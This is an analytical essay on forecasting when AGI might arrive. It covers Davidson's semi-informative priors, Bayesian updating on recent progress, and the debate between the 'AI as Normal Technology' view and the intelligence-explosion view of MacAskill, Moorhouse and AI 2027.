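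The conjectures have the best data, because mathematicians record when a problem was posed and whether it has been solved. Davidson still considers them the least informative class, since proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. Transformative technologies are a more relevant class but provide very little data. He assumes only two events in history were comparable to AGI, and there may have been none.

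Davidson calls all these arguments "fairly weak" and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The academics who reviewed the report suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Most remain unfulfilled after thousands of years, so a forecaster who thought them the closest match would choose a very low p. A p of 1/3,000 gives about a 0.5 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Another suggestion was the time from an idea to its realization. Getting from Charles Babbage's designs to Alan Turing's computers took about a century, which would support a much higher p.

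### Other ways to count the trials

Unless the start date is very early, it matters less than the reference class. This table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 for three values of p.

| Start of the count | p = 1/1,000 | p = 1/300 | p = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, when computing power like the brain's became affordable | 1.5 percent | 4.8 percent | 12 percent |
| 1956, the Dartmouth conference | 1.5 percent | 4.2 percent | 8.9 percent |
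| 1650, early attempts to express reasoning in symbols | 1.2 percent | 2.3 percent | 3.3 percent |
| 5000 BC, the first attempts to save labor | 0.2 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.2 percent |

In the last row, a year in ancient Egypt counts as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted years by how fast technology was advancing, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as 139 modern years. With p = 1/300, this weighting raises the chance from 0.2 to 3.1 percent.

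Counting years also doesn't account for how many people are working on a problem. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1 percent increase in the total number of researcher-years so far as a trial. Effort in American research as a whole has grown by about 4.3 percent a year, which gives a typical field about four trials a year. He estimated that AI research was growing by about 11 percent a year, which gives it about ten trials a year. This faster rate raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 7.9 percent.

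He also counted trials in computing power, treating each 1 percent increase in the largest amount used to develop an AI system as one trial. Spending rose from one dollar's worth of computing in 1956 to $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020, while prices fell about a hundred-billion-fold, which together amount to roughly 4,100 such increases. If the largest training run of 2036 cost $100 million and prices fell another hundredfold, there would be about 770 more.

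Davidson assumed that one doubling of accumulated research was worth about five doublings of computing power. On that basis, his 1/300 for a year becomes roughly 1/6,300 for a trial, and the calculation is:

770 / (6,300 + 4,100 + 770 − 1) = about 7 percent

If the largest run instead cost $100 billion, the chance would be about 13 percent. The cautious assumption was out of date almost immediately. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train.

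Davidson gave most weight to a mixture of all three ways of counting trials, added a 10 percent initial chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036. His low and high estimates were 1 and 18 percent. Changing what counted as a trial therefore roughly doubled the simple estimate of 4 percent, even though the assumed difficulty of AGI stayed the same.

### Objections and replies

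One objection to treating each year of research as a separate chance of success is that AGI may need many advances, each building on the last, so it had no real chance of arriving in 1957. Davidson tested a version of the model in which several separate advances are all necessary. When he kept the chance of success in the first 100 years the same, the chance by 2036 rose slightly, from 4.2 percent to between 5.4 and 6.9 percent, because success became less likely in the early years and more likely in the later ones. But this version, like the original, includes no assumption about how many of the advances are still missing. Someone who knew that three hard and unrelated ones remained would reach a much lower figure.

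A reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's explanation of Davidson's report, argues that a "first trial" of AGI makes no sense and has no probability. This is right about the first year alone, but Davidson chose p, the probability of success in each trial, by considering longer periods. The chance of success in 100 years, for example, is easier to compare with other research fields. Splitting each year into monthly trials would lower p but leave the forecast almost unchanged.

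Another reader of the *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should apply to other ambitious technologies, such as mind reading and greatly extended lifespans. Davidson replies in the report that most wild ideas have no serious research field behind them, and so deserve a lower p, an earlier start date or a higher chance of being impossible. For ideas that do, he accepts the objection as a useful check. If ten technologies each had a 4.2 percent chance of arriving by 2036, we should expect fewer than one of them to arrive, which seems reasonable. At 12 percent each, we should expect at least one, which is harder to believe.

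Some readers thought the estimate was too low. One commenter on Davidson's forum post argued that more people become interested in the timing of AGI as it approaches, so anyone asking about it is probably asking late in its development. But interest in a technology can also surge and then collapse, as interest in AI has done before.

### Does the prior still matter?

Davidson's 4.2 percent estimate was based on AGI not having arrived by 2020. Adding five more years without AGI lowers it to 11/379, or 2.9 percent, and lowers his combined estimate from 8.0 to 4.6 percent. A forecaster using this method would therefore have become less confident of AGI by 2036 during the years in which AI improved most.

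Davidson deliberately built his prior without considering what AI systems can do, and he presented the result as a starting point to be adjusted. He also wrote that such a prior is of little use when we can measure progress toward a goal directly, as engineers could by counting the transistors on a chip.

In 2021 he listed scientific research among the tasks on which AI was nowhere near human performance. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing some research tasks that would take a person several hours, and METR's time horizon had been doubling every few months. These measures are imperfect, and nobody knows what score would amount to AGI, but they are far more informative about the next ten years than the fact that AGI doesn't exist yet.

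A hypothetical example shows how much weight the prior keeps. Suppose that recent progress is ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as it is if AGI won't. Bayes' rule, which combines a prior with new evidence, then gives these results:

| Prior chance by 2036 | After evidence 10 times as likely if AGI is near | After evidence 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9 percent | 50 percent |
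| 4 percent | 29 percent | 81 percent |
| 18 percent | 69 percent | 96 percent |

The prior still makes a large difference unless the evidence is overwhelming. But whether the evidence changes the odds by a factor of 10 or 100 matters about as much as whether the prior is 1 percent or 18 percent, and the history of earlier technologies can't settle how strong the evidence is.

### AI as a normal technology

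AGI could also arrive without changing the economy quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor, who questioned the comparison between AI and personal computers, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's large effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor.

Bhide (2024), in *AI more gradual and diffuse than sudden and transformational*, reaches a similar conclusion simply by analogy, arguing that transformative technologies from the steam engine to mRNA vaccines evolved slowly, and so will AI. But whether those vaccines count as slow depends on the dates chosen. A list of slow cases also gives no reason why the next one must be slow.

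Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger because it identifies what causes the delay. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, separates four stages:

- invention, which produces new methods and abilities, such as large language models;
- innovation, which turns them into products, such as a code editor with AI built in;
- early adoption, as when individuals use AI to create simple apps;
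- adaptation, in which people and organizations change how they work to suit the technology.

Each stage has its own limits. A model may do well on tests and still fail too often for a company to build a product on it. People then need time to learn the product, and firms need to change jobs, contracts and responsibilities before they get most of the benefit. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarizing the essay, writes that transformative effects are expected to take decades because human and institutional change limits how fast a technology spreads.

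Suppose that these stages would take 5, 5, 15 and 20 years, or 45 in total. If AI makes invention ten times as fast, the total falls only to 40.5 years, because the other stages take as long as before. This is the best reason to think that rapid progress in models need not bring rapid change elsewhere. American factories, for example, installed electric motors long before they reorganized around them.

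The argument is weakest in assuming that AI speeds up only the first stage. AI can write the software that turns a model into a product, and it may help train employees or redesign their work. The stages can also overlap, and a new firm has no old organization to change. If AI also halved each of the later stages, the total in the example would be about 20 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since extended the argument. Their May 2025 article "AGI is not a milestone", listed on their newsletter, denies that crossing any threshold of ability would have sudden effects. In September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated their thesis as a long causal chain from better AI to its effects on society. It argues that both benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, and that this would remain true even if AI systems began to improve themselves. Kapoor was still making the case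 in January 2026, when Authors Alliance advertised a discussion with him (*Future Knowledge live recording*, 2026).

The original essay is meant to present a worldview, not to answer every counterargument. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes the view hard to test. If both a ten-year and a fifty-year transition count as normal, almost nothing that happens before 2035 could refute the view.

### A century of progress in a decade

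The opposing argument is that earlier technologies developed at the speed of human researchers, and AI may change the speed of research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) argues on this basis that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less.

A year of progress here means roughly what people would achieve in a year if research continued at its recent pace without a large contribution from AI. A century of progress in a decade is therefore ten times that pace. If the twentieth century had run ten times as fast, the US Army's bomb program would have gone from its start to the first nuclear test in about three and a half months instead of 2 years and 11 months.

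Davidson's report includes an equation from the economics of research that gives a rough idea of what fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would require. In the equation, technology advances by a fixed percentage for each 1 percent increase in the total amount of past research, which allows for new ideas becoming harder to find. If human research grows at 4.3 percent a year, the total becomes about 67 times as large in a century. To make the same progress in ten years, the total would have to grow by about 52 percent a year.

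The number of human researchers could never grow that fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could, since they estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing roughly 25-fold a year, more than 500 times as fast as the work done by humans. Once AI systems can do most of a researcher's job, even much slower growth would satisfy the equation.

But the equation includes only researchers. Chemists also need laboratories, and a thousand AI chemists who share one laboratory will spend most of their time waiting for results. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognize this problem, and expect AI to help by choosing better experiments and eventually by running robots and factories. It is uncertain how much this would help, and the estimate of 25-fold growth does not account for it.

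MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that governments and other institutions change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this slowness to hold back AI's effects and give people time to adjust. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that technology will advance anyway, and that governments will have to make a century's worth of decisions in a few years.

### The AI 2027 scenario and its first grades

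*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might speed up AI research. It measures the speedup with a "progress multiplier", the number of months a company's human researchers would need, working without AI, to improve AI methods as much as the company does in one month with it. In the scenario, the leading company's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. It rises to 4 in March 2027, when AI can replace the company's best programmers, and to about 50 by September 2027.

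This measure is narrower than MacAskill and Moorhouse's. A company that makes a year of progress in AI methods every week has not made a year of progress in medicine or batteries. The scenario depends on AI research being unusually easy to speed up, because researchers can do most of it on computers.

In February 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of their predictions about the general course of events were on schedule. At that pace, a change the scenario expected to take 13 months would take 20.

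If the whole AI 2027 scenario ran at that pace from its publication, programming would be automated in about March 2028 instead of March 2027, and superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, would arrive in about the spring of 2029 instead of late 2027. Most skeptics expected a much longer delay. AI 2027 had also presented 2027 as the single most likely year, while the midpoints of its authors' forecasts were mostly later.

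However, the grade is only weak evidence about the rest of the scenario, because the predictions for 2025 mostly extended existing trends. The scenario's distinctive claim is that AI will then multiply the speed of its own development, mainly in 2027. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before is closer to a test of that claim. That speedup is well short of a multiplier of 50, and researchers dispute how much of it AI caused.

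### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. In a joint article for *Asterisk* magazine in November 2025, writers from both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built AGI in a strong sense, and that such a system would not be normal if people developed and deployed it soon. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting something very like AGI within a few decades. If that reading is right, much of the dispute is about pace.

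The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI wouldn't be normal even if its effects were gradual. Its author concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labor market in 2035, but thinks AI could transform human life more than any earlier technology. This is a fair objection to the word "normal", but it doesn't help forecasters, because an unprecedented technology can still take fifty years to spread.

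A more important disagreement is whether AI must spread widely before it has major effects. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on hospitals, law firms and other organizations that have to fit AI into existing work. In *AI 2027*, the decisive events happen inside one company, which uses its own models to build better ones. This is still deployment, but it needs few customers and no regulatory approval, so past adoption lags are a poor guide to how long it would take.

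Physical bottlenecks are a more serious objection to the fast view. If a new drug takes ten years to develop, and eight of them are spent on clinical trials, instant thinking would save at most two years. But AI could also increase the number of drugs in trials at once, which would speed up medicine as a whole even though each drug's trials still took eight years. The Manhattan Project similarly saved time by trying several methods in parallel. How much this helps depends on the supply of laboratories, patients and factories, which AI would have to expand as well.

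Regulation could slow AI most in medicine, transport and other areas where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such fields to adopt AI slowly. Their critics reply that rivalry between companies or countries may lead governments to relax the rules. Regulation has slowed earlier technologies, such as genetically modified crops, but governments have also relaxed rules, as when they gave Covid vaccines emergency authorization.

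The next table lists observations that would help decide between the two views. The cutoffs are judgment calls, and results between them would leave the question open.

| Question | By the end of | Favors slow change | Favors fast change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast is AI itself improving? | 2028 | At most twice the rate of 2023–2025 | At least five times that rate for a full year |
| What share of American work hours involves AI? | 2030 | Under 10 percent | Over 40 percent |
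| How long do new drugs take from first human trial to approval? | 2032 | About as long as in the early 2020s | Half as long, without emergency rules |
| How fast is American output per hour growing? | 2032 | Under 2.5 percent a year | Over 5 percent a year for three years |

Fast improvement in AI by 2028 would support *AI 2027* but would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that their argument survives self-improving AI. A productivity boom by 2032 would be much harder for them to explain. Low use of AI at work in 2030 would be evidence against a rapid economic transformation, but a company could still be quietly using AI to make much better AI. The strongest evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor would be if AI improved five times as fast through 2028 and productivity still grew at its usual rate in 2032.
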